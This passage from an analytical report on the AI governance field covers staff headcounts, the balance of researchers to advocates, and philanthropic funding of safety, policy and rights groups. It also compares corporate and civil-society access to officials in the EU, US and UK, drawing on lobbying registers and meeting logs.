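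The compiler found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. Where only some of the staff worked on AI safety, the compiler guessed the share. The estimate of 40 for GovAI matches its annual report. Other estimates were far off. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would lower its estimate from 25 full-time equivalents to about six. A researcher at a Berkeley centre on the technical list said the centre had about 18 relevant people, not 10.

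The total also mixes organisations that try to influence decisions with those that make them:

| Part of the count | FTE |
|---|---|
| Government offices in the UK, EU and US | 85 |
| State-backed bodies in China | 15 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 20 |
| Open Philanthropy, a funder | 15 |
| All other organisations | 354 |

The European AI Office is the largest entry, with 50 FTE, although it is one of the bodies the other organisations lobby. Excluding governments, companies and the funder reduces the count by more than a quarter.

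The non-technical list omits LawAI, which has 28 staff, as well as IAPS, RAND, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. AI Now, with 15 FTE, is the only rights group listed, so EFF, EPIC, Access Now and the unions are not counted. A commenter complained that many Chinese groups were missing from the technical list. The non-technical list has four Chinese groups, including Concordia AI but not Concordia's partner, Shanghai AI Laboratory.

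Lists from the same community also disagree. The AISafety.com map of March 2026 labelled 23 entries as advocacy, but only seven of them were among the 45 organisations in the headcount. Some of the missing 16 were new, and most are small, so they would add few staff. But they include the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of violating SB 53.

The compiler had put non-technical staff at about 100 in 2022, so the new total suggests nearly fivefold growth in three years. The 20 organisations that date from 2023 or later have 195 FTE, about half of the increase. The 25 older ones have 294, almost three times the entire 2022 estimate. Either they grew very fast or the 2022 estimate missed many of their staff, and probably both. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period. Adding a label to a profile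 is easy, but this figure does not depend on anyone's list of organisations. The field has clearly grown a lot, though its exact growth rate is unknown.

### Researchers and advocates

In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, counted the people doing research and advocacy in US AI governance. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to sort people by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and staff in government relations, communications and engagement as advocates. He split managers and support staff according to their organisation's mix of work. He found 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 full-time-equivalent advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

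Researchers also talk to officials, so he tested what would happen if they all spent a tenth of their time on advocacy. That would move about 20 FTE out of research, which he counted as about 10 full-time advocates because he assumed part-time advocates are half as effective. The ratio of research to advocacy then falls to about 182 to 66, or 2.8 to 1. On these assumptions, researchers would have to spend almost half their time on advocacy for the two to be equal.

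His choices about whom to include matter somewhat more. Adding the British researchers he left out, at GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises the ratio to 4.8. He also excluded the ten people at his own organisation, because most AI safety donors had refused to fund it and he expected the staff to need new jobs soon. If all ten counted as advocates, the ratio would be 3.1. Researchers outnumber advocates in the group he had in mind under any of these choices.

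Job titles are a weaker guide to what people do. IAPS and LawAI advise officials directly, but Green-Lowe's rule would probably class most of their staff as researchers. An average of a tenth of their time may be too low an estimate for institutes like these.

Outsiders cannot check the count because Green-Lowe did not publish the names, though he offered to share them with people who had a good reason. Some organisations prefer not to be associated with AI safety, and he feared that a public list would distract from his argument. His criteria included anyone who supported some form of active AI governance, which would cover rights groups, but 55.75 FTE is very small for a country with EFF, EPIC, CDT, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and several unions working on AI. If he missed 20 such groups with three advocates each, the ratio would drop to about 1.7.

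Green-Lowe concludes from the ratio that a field with few advocates wastes most of its research, because research reduces risk only if somebody uses it to persuade officials. In the same way, a building site with one carpenter gains little from a fifth surveyor. He places much academic work four steps away from changing a company's incentives. The comparison with surveyors is not quite fair, since any number of advocates can use the same paper, sometimes years later, and officials can read it themselves. His better evidence comes from Congress, where in one month he saw staff in at least five offices surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. More advocates could inform such staff whatever the ratio is.

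In September 2025 Rethink Priorities, the legal home of IAPS, published a wider review by Michael Dickens, covering 34 areas of work and 77 organisations. Its main finding was that too few people turn safety research into laws by drafting clauses, briefing officials and explaining the case to the public. Rethink Priorities' summary gives "quick estimates" that spending on this work is less than a tenth of spending on research.

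Dickens cited Green-Lowe's ratio for the shortage of advocates and made no serious attempt to estimate how much work went into each activity, so this is not a separate measurement of the gap. The project was meant to cover the whole field, but Dickens chose two subjects, advocacy on existential risk and the effects of AI on animals, before listing projects. Work that Dickens set aside at the start therefore could not turn up as neglected. Dickens acknowledges this, along with having three months for the project and no background in policy.

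What a reviewer calls neglected also depends on the reviewer's values. Dickens takes the principles of effective altruism and the importance of animal welfare as given, and so finds that work on AI and animals is neglected. A civil-rights lawyer using the same method could find a shortage of people who challenge police facial recognition.

The claim that advocacy is neglected is fairly convincing for existential-risk groups. BlueDot's interviewees and the survey of AI safety leaders also suggested this. The gap may have narrowed since Dickens recommended drafting legislation on existential risk, because ControlAI has now drafted Alex Sobel's bill in Britain.

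The claim is much weaker for the whole field, because the ratio of researchers to advocates depends on how organisations are labelled. The September 2025 headcount lists 161 FTE at organisations labelled "research" and 79 at those labelled "advocacy", or 2 to 1. Another 223 FTE are at organisations labelled "governance", which include both GovAI and Encode, a group that drafts and lobbies for bills. Counting all of them as researchers raises the ratio to 4.9 to 1. Including rights groups would lower it, since their main work is complaints, lawsuits and joint letters. Adding the industry lobbyists on Bloomberg Government's map would probably put advocates in the majority, and most of them would then be working for companies.

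## Grant records

Headcounts don't show who pays the staff. Grant databases, foundation announcements and tax filings show some of this funding, but they mix pledges, approved grants and payments. A foundation may pledge a sum for the coming years, approve particular grants out of it and then pay those grants in instalments. The same money can appear at each stage, so adding pledges to payments can count it twice.

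Published figures for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, cover commitments, pledges, approved grants and payments. Fortune (2026) reported its $1 billion pledge of March 2026, which followed an earlier commitment to spend $25 billion. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese report on its tax filing, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It gave about $41 million in all of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Adding these figures together would give more than $27 billion, although less than $1 billion had reached recipients.

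The other large funders also publish figures of different kinds:

| Funder | Amount and period | What the amount is | Mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025 | Grants committed | Technical AI safety, security, training |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025 | Donations it directed | Work on catastrophic AI risk |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million in 2025 | Grants recommended | Existential-risk groups |
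| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years from 2025 | Pledge by ten foundations | Rights groups, think tanks, education, the arts |
| European AI & Society Fund | €13.6 million since 2020 | Grants awarded | European public interest groups |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $41 million in 2025 | Grants made | Community nonprofits |

### Who pays the existential-risk groups

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Its commitments in the table's three fields doubled in a year, from $168 million in 2024. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion for the year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. In March its chief executive had written in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase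 dramatically in 2026.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, and just over $200 million of that came from other donors.

None of these totals shows how much went to governance. Technical AI safety received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. If the $351 million total is based on the same categories, at most $194 million was left for everything else, including security and training. The grants that Coefficient Giving highlighted in 2026 went mostly to research. Resolution, a new organisation researching how to make AI systems reliable, got $160 million. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research,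 a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

Governance institutes get much less. The think tank IAPS received $11.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, which copies entries from grant databases. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* lists a $3.0 million grant to GovAI, about a quarter of what GovAI spent that year.

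The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 it recommended grants to 89 organisations, and about 86% of the money went to AI work. It is much smaller than Coefficient Giving but more willing to fund campaigns, and it has supported PauseAI, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Future of Life Institute received a very large donation from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, and also makes grants. It rarely funded other lobbying groups before it made a fairly large grant to Encode.

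Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and its running total grew by $177 million in the first half of 2026. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures plans to give about $100 million this year. It is also working with the Astralis Foundation on the foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, one of the few large funding calls devoted to governance. The call offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. These funders give to and through one another, so their totals partly overlap.

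A growing part of this money depends on the success of AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna were major early investors in Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving is preparing for many new donors as the AI boom makes more people rich. It is hard to tell how much the founders and staff of AI companies already give, because US law makes their donations to election committees public but charities need not publish their donors' names.

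### Who pays the rights groups

In autumn 2025, ten US foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years to a coalition called Humanity AI. Each will make grants in at least one of five areas (democracy, education, culture, labour and security), according to the MacArthur Foundation. The foundations coordinate grants from their own budgets and also pay into a shared fund. The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's network, have long supported digital rights groups but are not among the ten.

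The shared fund made its first grants in May 2026. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, ten organisations got $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, CDT and DAIR. Another $3 million went to a project led by the research institute Data & Society on how communities can have a say in AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call. The MacArthur Foundation separately announced $10 million from its own budget, including $2 million each for AI Now, Brookings and the London School of Economics.

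The open call began in September. It accepts only US nonprofits, and Humanity AI (2026) limited it to education, labour and culture, which excludes democracy and security, the two areas closest to AI law. The coalition has not said how much of the $500 million will pay for governance. Even if all of it did, $100 million a year would be about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The gap in governance funding alone is probably much smaller, because much of Coefficient Giving's money goes to technical research.

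Other large pledges for AI have even less to do with governance. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, social workers and similar staff, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

European groups have far less money to share. The European AI & Society Fund reports in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* that it raised €10 million in 18 months. Since 2020 it has awarded an average of under €3 million a year, shared among organisations in 27 countries. Its funding partners include the Hewlett Foundation and an initiative of the Omidyar Group, so some of this money may also appear in those funders' own totals.

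### Company money and the OpenAI Foundation

Some think tanks take money directly from technology companies, as CSET does from Google.org and Nvidia. The much larger OpenAI Foundation held about $140 billion in OpenAI shares and $27 billion in rights to more at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

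The foundation cannot easily spend most of this wealth, because it is held in shares of a company that has not yet gone public. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, still called its first round of grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money", The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

Little of the OpenAI Foundation's grant money has gone to organisations that try to influence AI rules. Inside Philanthropy (2026) lists $40.5 million in December 2025 and $9.5 million in June 2026, both from a fund for nonprofits across the US. A second $50 million followed in October for 163 organisations that work on community services, the arts and local journalism, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The foundation also has an "AI resilience" programme, which it describes as support for "practical technical solutions" and which covers subjects such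 as biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety. An outside estimate puts its AI safety grants at about $250 million in 2026, which would make it one of the largest funders of such research, though not of advocacy.

Some organisations receive money from both foundations and companies. Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies founded in 2016, received one of Humanity AI's $500,000 grants, although Humanity AI is a coalition that wants to reduce AI developers' influence.

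### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws, ran out of money in 2025 after about two years. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with evaluations by independent auditors. Its staff met with congressional offices more than 400 times. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, defended the group's work in a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, and a former colleague wrote a separate account after it closed.

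The colleague says they don't really know whether the work had an impact. Congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills in three cases, including changes that gave a safety office more power, but none of the changes is law. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom CAIP had endorsed, later questioned AI companies about their security commitments in words similar to CAIP's own.

Both accounts blame funders for preferring research to advocacy. The colleague estimates that between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding goes to direct lobbying. The range is wide because the estimate starts from published grants, and some funders say they may not publish political ones. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave the colleague a best guess of 2.5%, which the colleague converts to about $20 million a year. The shortage is also partly due to tax law, because donations to US groups that mainly lobby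 are not tax-deductible and many foundations cannot fund such groups.

Green-Lowe, who also counted the researchers and advocates, looked for the cause among the funders' staff. He reviewed the careers of people who assess grants at five AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He counted anyone with several years of experience in political persuasion as one advocacy expert, a borderline case as half, and someone with minor experience as 15%. He found 5 advocacy experts and 19 researchers. He thinks researchers find it easier to see the value of other researchers' work. The result depends partly on his definition, since he classed policy research as research even at a Washington think tank. Similar backgrounds also don't prove that the grant decisions were biased.

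The former colleague admits that CAIP also made serious mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. Several people familiar with the funders told the colleague that these problems, rather than hostility to advocacy, explained most of CAIP's difficulty raising money. The colleague gave CAIP's mistakes more weight after hearing this.

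The funders have said little in public. Green-Lowe sent all five a draft of his criticism, and several corrected factual errors. One grant manager warned that such complaints would make it harder to recruit the politically experienced staff he wanted. According to Green-Lowe, none of the five funders explained how they judge political projects without such staff. The former colleague reports that funders worry in general that a weak group may use up legislators' time that a better one needs, and that lobbying can backfire by turning AI safety into a partisan issue or locking bad rules into law.

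CAIP probably closed both because of its own record and because little money was available for lobbying. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed it, and Open Philanthropy recommended a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group in Washington. The large funders were willing to pay for some advocacy, so CAIP's own record must have mattered. But the field spends perhaps a fortieth of its money on lobbying, which leaves a lobbying group with problems very few other funders to approach. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to fund CAIP, and has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

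### The charge that funders set the agenda

CAIP's staff thought funders chose the wrong kind of work. Other critics argue more broadly that a few donors decide which problems a whole field takes seriously. Politico made this complaint about existential-risk groups in its 2023 report on the congressional fellows paid by Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", according to a copy of the notice on Granted AI. A project on police facial recognition would have had little chance. The funder also told applicants that many strong candidates would hold views quite different from those of its staff. It therefore chose the subject openly and left the conclusions to the applicants. An institute that relies on Coefficient Giving for much of its budget still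 has good reason to keep to that subject, whether or not anyone asks it to.

A second complaint is about Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic, which lead some critics to suspect that the funder avoids paying for campaigns that would restrain AI companies. According to Justen, whose own employer takes Coefficient Giving's money, the funder's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's co-founders. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in the company was worth more than $500 million.

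Moskovitz is giving away most of his fortune, so personal greed is an unlikely motive. He and Tuna also reportedly moved their Anthropic stake into a separate nonprofit in early 2025, which removes the private profit, though a more valuable Anthropic would still mean more money for charity. Critics could more plausibly argue that people who trust Anthropic tend to hire and fund others who do, without consciously favouring them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund funded both CAIP and PauseAI while Open Philanthropy declined to fund CAIP, which gives this argument some support. But the two funders may have differed for many other reasons, including how they judged CAIP's management.

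The conflict of interest is more direct at the OpenAI Foundation. Its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's share price, so a law that cut the company's profits would also cut the foundation's grants. Bret Taylor chairs the foundation's board and, according to Fortune, also chairs OpenAI's. Philanthropic leaders told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation's early giving had done little to answer their questions about its governance and independence.

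The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the OpenAI Foundation's new structure. Its community grants are unrestricted, and grantees may use any company's AI tools or none. These are real protections, and a local arts group has little influence on AI law anyway. The greater risk is that nonprofits will hesitate to criticise OpenAI in case they want a grant later. Grant records would not show this, and critics have not yet documented an example.

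Rights funders also steer their grantees. Humanity AI gives priority to projects that use open models over closed ones, a contested position in AI policy. It invites projects that "challenge AI that doesn't serve communities", the kind of work Disha Verma said funders in India would not support. But applicants must be US organisations, so groups like the ones Verma described cannot apply.

### What grant records leave out

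Many grants are never made public. Longview does not list most of its grants, and some institutes, such as LawAI, do not name their donors. Totals based on public records can therefore be much too low. Justen put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk since 2016 at more than $530 million, but the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, reports $519 million for 2024 and 2025 alone. It had already been funding AI work for eight years by 2024, so Justen's figure almost certainly leaves out a lot.

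Grant records may also give little detail about what a grant paid for. The grants to IAPS and GovAI were for "general support", so the money could have paid for a paper, a briefing for officials or rent. The records can help to show who funds existential-risk groups, think tanks and rights groups, but they rarely show whether the money was spent on engaging governments, companies or the public.

Organisations that don't rely on grants are missing from grant records. Hollywood's unions pay for their bargaining over AI from members' dues, and RAND does much of its research under government contracts. AI companies employ their own policy and safety staff, whose salaries don't appear in grant databases. For OpenAI, the records would include only what its foundation gives away, not the company's own spending on AI policy.

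## Lobbying registers, meeting logs and guest lists

Lobbying registers cover some of what companies spend on influencing AI rules, which grant records leave out. Meeting logs and guest lists name the people officials agreed to see. Governments designed these records for lobbying of every kind, so few single out AI. Researchers either search the entries for words such as "artificial intelligence" or use a wider category such as digital policy, and figures from the two methods are easy to confuse.

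### Brussels

The best figures on AI alone come from 2023, when the EU was finishing its AI Act. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations (including ten with Google), 12 were with civil society and one was with academics.

Meetings at the European Parliament were a little more balanced. By October 2023 its members had registered 277 meetings on AI that year, two-thirds of them with industry and about one in ten with civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found these meetings by searching meeting titles for AI in any language, so it would have missed one that a member had labelled "digital policy".

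Later figures mostly cover wider subjects, partly because the Commission stopped sorting its meetings by topic in 2024. Digital companies declared €151 million in lobbying spending in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 (Stieffatre, 2025, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*). The underlying study, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, also counted 890 lobbyists. The spending and lobbyist totals both include work on subjects such as telecoms and consumer law. OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral had only recently arrived in Brussels, so most of the money came from older firms such as Meta.

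LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a much lower figure for tech, €73 million a year, because it counts only the 23 tech companies and associations that each declare at least €1 million. Their combined budgets have risen by 58% since 2020. The companies declare these amounts themselves. LobbyControl found at least 16 large declarations, across all sectors, that looked implausibly high, and suspects other companies of declaring too little.

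NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' closest advisers, on all subjects, fell from 22% under Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission to 16% under her second, which took office in December 2024. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access?*, also found 16% in a larger set of meetings that included about 1,100 more officials. Kergueno, who works for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, says von der Leyen had published only three meetings of her own by April 2025, and that the one with a self-described NGO was with the World Economic Forum. The 84% business share for 2025 covers meetings about "simplification" of EU rules in general, not AI specifically.

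The closest recent evidence on AI concerns the Digital Omnibus, which would loosen the AI Act and privacy rules. While drafting it, the Commission held five workshops on how the existing rules worked in practice. LobbyControl reports that 114 of the 138 attendees were companies and nine were civil-society organisations. Google had 22 meetings about the package, according to Dagens PS's *Google fick 302 möten i Bryssel*, a Swedish summary of a Financial Times analysis. Simplification was meant to help businesses, so officials had a reason to ask them which rules were hard to follow. But the package would also affect people whose data companies hold, and few organisations at the workshops represented them.

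### Washington

US lobbyists must describe what they lobbied on, so researchers can search their filings for AI. The consumer group Public Citizen searched five years of filings. Its report, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), found that 3,570 people reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022, and worked for 1,024 clients.

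OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, counted 774 organisations for the same year in an analysis that Truthout reprinted as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Public Citizen's wider search terms probably explain part of the gap. Both groups count a lobbyist who mentioned AI once among many subjects the same as one who worked on nothing else. That may be why Intuit, which makes tax software, ranks fourth in Public Citizen's list of the biggest employers of AI lobbyists.

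Nobody has published a share for nonprofits alone. The closest figure comes from Public Citizen, which counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, 82% were for companies and their trade associations, and 18% were for unions, universities and advocacy groups combined. Universities often lobby for research money, so the share for the organisations in this reference must be smaller than 18%. Companies and their associations also made up 91 of the 100 clients with the most lobbyists.

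Even so, 18% is 1,094 pairings, far more than the 55.75 full-time advocates Jason Green-Lowe found when he counted US AI governance staff. The two numbers measure different things, since most of these lobbyists spend only part of their time on AI, but the gap still supports the suspicion that Green-Lowe's count missed many people outside the AI safety community. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which lobbies on biased algorithms and surveillance, spent $1.8 million on all its lobbying in 2025, compared with Microsoft's $10.1 million.

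Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Such totals are estimates, because filings do not divide each client's spending by subject. Companies can also choose between two accounting methods. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that a watchdog group put the three companies' spending from July to September 2026 at $7.5 million, while the figures in their own filings add up to $5.79 million. By either count, the quarter was the highest on record for each company.

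Spending totals don't show which policies a company wants. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told Infobae that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation, but Anthropic, which spent $2.11 million that quarter, nearly as much as Nvidia, endorsed California's SB 53 and has funded a political group that favours regulation. The two companies have also taken opposite sides on selling advanced chips to China. A chart of rising AI lobbying adds their spending together, even when they lobby for opposing policies. It also leaves out donations to super PACs, which are recorded separately as election spending.

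### London

Britain publishes records of its ministers' meetings with outside organisations. *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (Transparency International UK, 2026) searched these records and Scotland's, and found 42 contacts about AI in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. Some of the increase must be because many ordinary subjects, from schools to hospitals, now involve AI. The Scottish records describe what each side wanted. Of 103 meetings since 2022, 63% promoted wider use of AI or the building of data centres, and 9% dealt with risks.

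The original logs are short enough to read in full. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's log for October to December 2025 (DSIT, 2026) lists about 80 meetings for Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister and now the AI minister. Most were with AI companies, chip makers and investors. On 7 October Narayan met three chip companies, a venture capital firm and the Center for AI Safety, the only existential-risk group in the log. Five other meetings were with charities and campaigns concerned with online safety, including a roundtable on research by the Molly Rose Foundation, which was set up after Molly Russell's death. GovAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute do not appear.

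Liz Kendall, the department's secretary of state, discussed AI and jobs with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), and AI and copyright with Universal Music, Sony Music and the singer Elton John. Musicians and publishers are not usually counted among AI governance organisations, but that quarter they had more meetings with her on AI than all the think tanks combined. One quarter is a small sample, though, and GovAI had attended a roundtable on AI and jobs with her predecessor in May 2025.

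Meetings about data centres were more one-sided. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) examined ministers' meetings from July 2024 to June 2026, while the government was choosing "AI Growth Zones", areas where data centres get faster planning permission and help with energy. Businesses and their associations had 84% of the meetings. Ministers met no environmental organisations and only two community groups, both after choosing the groups' areas as zones. europeanpowell, an adviser to the report, adds in *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026) that think tanks and research institutes made up 3.6% of the organisations at the meetings and that a union attended once. That meeting was on 9 January 2025, two working days before the government published its AI plan and too late to change much.

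| Record | Subject | Business share | Civil-society share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission meetings, 2023 (Corporate Europe Observatory) | AI | 87% | 12% |
| Meetings of members of the European Parliament, January to October 2023 (Corporate Europe Observatory) | AI | 67% | About 10% |
| Meetings with commissioners' advisers since December 2024 (LobbyControl) | All policy | 69% | 16% |
| Digital Omnibus workshops, 2025 (LobbyControl) | Digital rules, including AI | 83% of attendees | 7% of attendees |
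| US lobbyist–client pairings, 2025 (Tanglis and O'Grady) | AI, data centres, autonomous vehicles | 82% | Under 18% |
| UK ministers' meetings, July 2024 to June 2026 (Spotlight on Corruption) | Data centres | 84% | Two community groups |

Business has at least two-thirds of the access in every row, although the rows count different things. Campaign groups did almost all the counting. Spotlight on Corruption wants a halt to new data centres, and Public Citizen lobbies on AI itself. Their numbers come from official records that critics could check, so invented figures are unlikely. Their choices about what to count matter more, such as which meetings are about AI and whether a company's meeting about apprenticeships belongs in the same total as one about weakening a law.

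The categories also obscure most differences between outside organisations. "Civil society" in the Brussels figures could mean European Digital Rights or the Future of Life Institute, and a think tank may count as civil society or as research. Finding out whether existential-risk groups or rights groups get more meetings requires reading the logs name by name.

### Meetings that leave no trace

Britain's lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby for paying clients. Staff who lobby for their own employer, whether that is Google or a charity, do not have to register. Transparency International UK found that at most 4% of the organisations in ministers' meeting logs were on the register. The logs are also incomplete, because ministers do not have to report WhatsApp messages, emails or unplanned phone calls. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the US software company Palantir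 had lobbied a health minister over WhatsApp about using its software on patients' records. The exchange became public only through a freedom-of-information request.

Political advisers don't have to declare meetings. Varun Chandra, business adviser to then prime minister Keir Starmer, met executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. At least four of the meetings dealt with changing regulations, according to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*. Chandra also offered to help Oracle's UK head meet the prime minister. The Guardian confirmed the meetings only after 12 months of information requests. Downing Street replied, correctly, that meeting businesses was a core part of the adviser's job, which is why such meetings matter.

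These gaps leave out contact by campaigners as well as companies. ControlAI's briefings of parliamentarians do not appear in ministers' logs, and backbench MPs do not have to publish their meetings. CeSIA's conversations with ministers' advisers in Paris are known mainly because its head wrote about them. Companies can afford more private contact than either group, so complete records would probably show a larger difference between companies and campaigners.

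Information requests do not always fill the gaps. The Good Lobby's *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation?* describes requests to European governments for records of their AI meetings. DSIT refused because of the cost, Spain's economy ministry said its minutes were internal notes, and Ireland blacked out passages to protect companies' commercial interests. Routine publication is also slow. DSIT released its October to December 2025 log in late March 2026, long after some of the decisions discussed in those meetings. The government abolished the department in July, as Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026) reported, and split its work between other departments. Researchers will now have to piece together AI meetings from several sets of records.

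### Who gets invited

Officials also choose whom to invite to summits, hearings and drafting groups. The best-known guest list is from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government invited about as many universities and civil-society organisations as companies. The Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience attended, as did the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, CDT, Brookings, Carnegie and RAND. Conjecture, the company from which ControlAI grew, was listed under industry.

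The TUC, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data organised an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, from more than 100 organisations and individuals. The signatories called the summit a closed event that had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI and concentrated on remote existential risks. The guest list partly supports the complaint. Several researchers on bias and corporate power had seats, but no trade union did. The agenda centred on the most capable models.

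Later hosts widened the subject and the guest list, although the Seoul summit of May 2024 was smaller. It produced safety commitments from 16 companies. Paris brought together more than 1,000 people in February 2025 and gave more attention to jobs, public-interest AI and the environment, which disappointed many existential-risk groups. Delhi added a large public exhibition in February 2026. Access was still unequal. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appeared on stage with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, while smaller groups from poorer countries still faced the travel costs that respondents described to CIVICUS.

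In Washington, Senator Chuck Schumer held a series of closed "AI Insight Forums" in 2023. The first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Sam Altman, the head of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, and the president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Public hearings are easier to study. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It examined which ideas about AI the senators and witnesses took for granted, on the theory that industry can gain most by shaping what everyone assumes, a kind of influence that counting witnesses by employer would miss.

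By September 2026 the White House guest list had narrowed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed with President Trump to police themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", Infobae reported.

Drafting groups matter more than summits because their members work on the text. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models in 2024 and 2025. Companies that make such models had their own workshops with the drafters. The other 350 or so organisations, including rights groups, academics and smaller European firms, could join only working groups and crowded plenary sessions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* adds that, according to its sources, these organisations never received the minutes they had been promised.

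The Commission held separate workshops for the model makers because they would have to follow the code. The companies didn't get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign it. A few outsiders, such as GovAI's policy director and LawAI's director, also worked more closely on the text than any of the 350 organisations. They took part as individual experts, so a count of participating organisations would miss them. Rights groups have fewer people with the technical or legal expertise that leads to such roles.

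The AI Act also relies on technical standards. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover, so whoever writes them decides much of what the law means in practice. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, run the committee that writes them. Its members join through national standards organisations and attend years of unpaid meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Employers with a commercial interest in the outcome can pay staff to attend, while a small rights group would have to give up a large part of one person's year.

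### From access to influence

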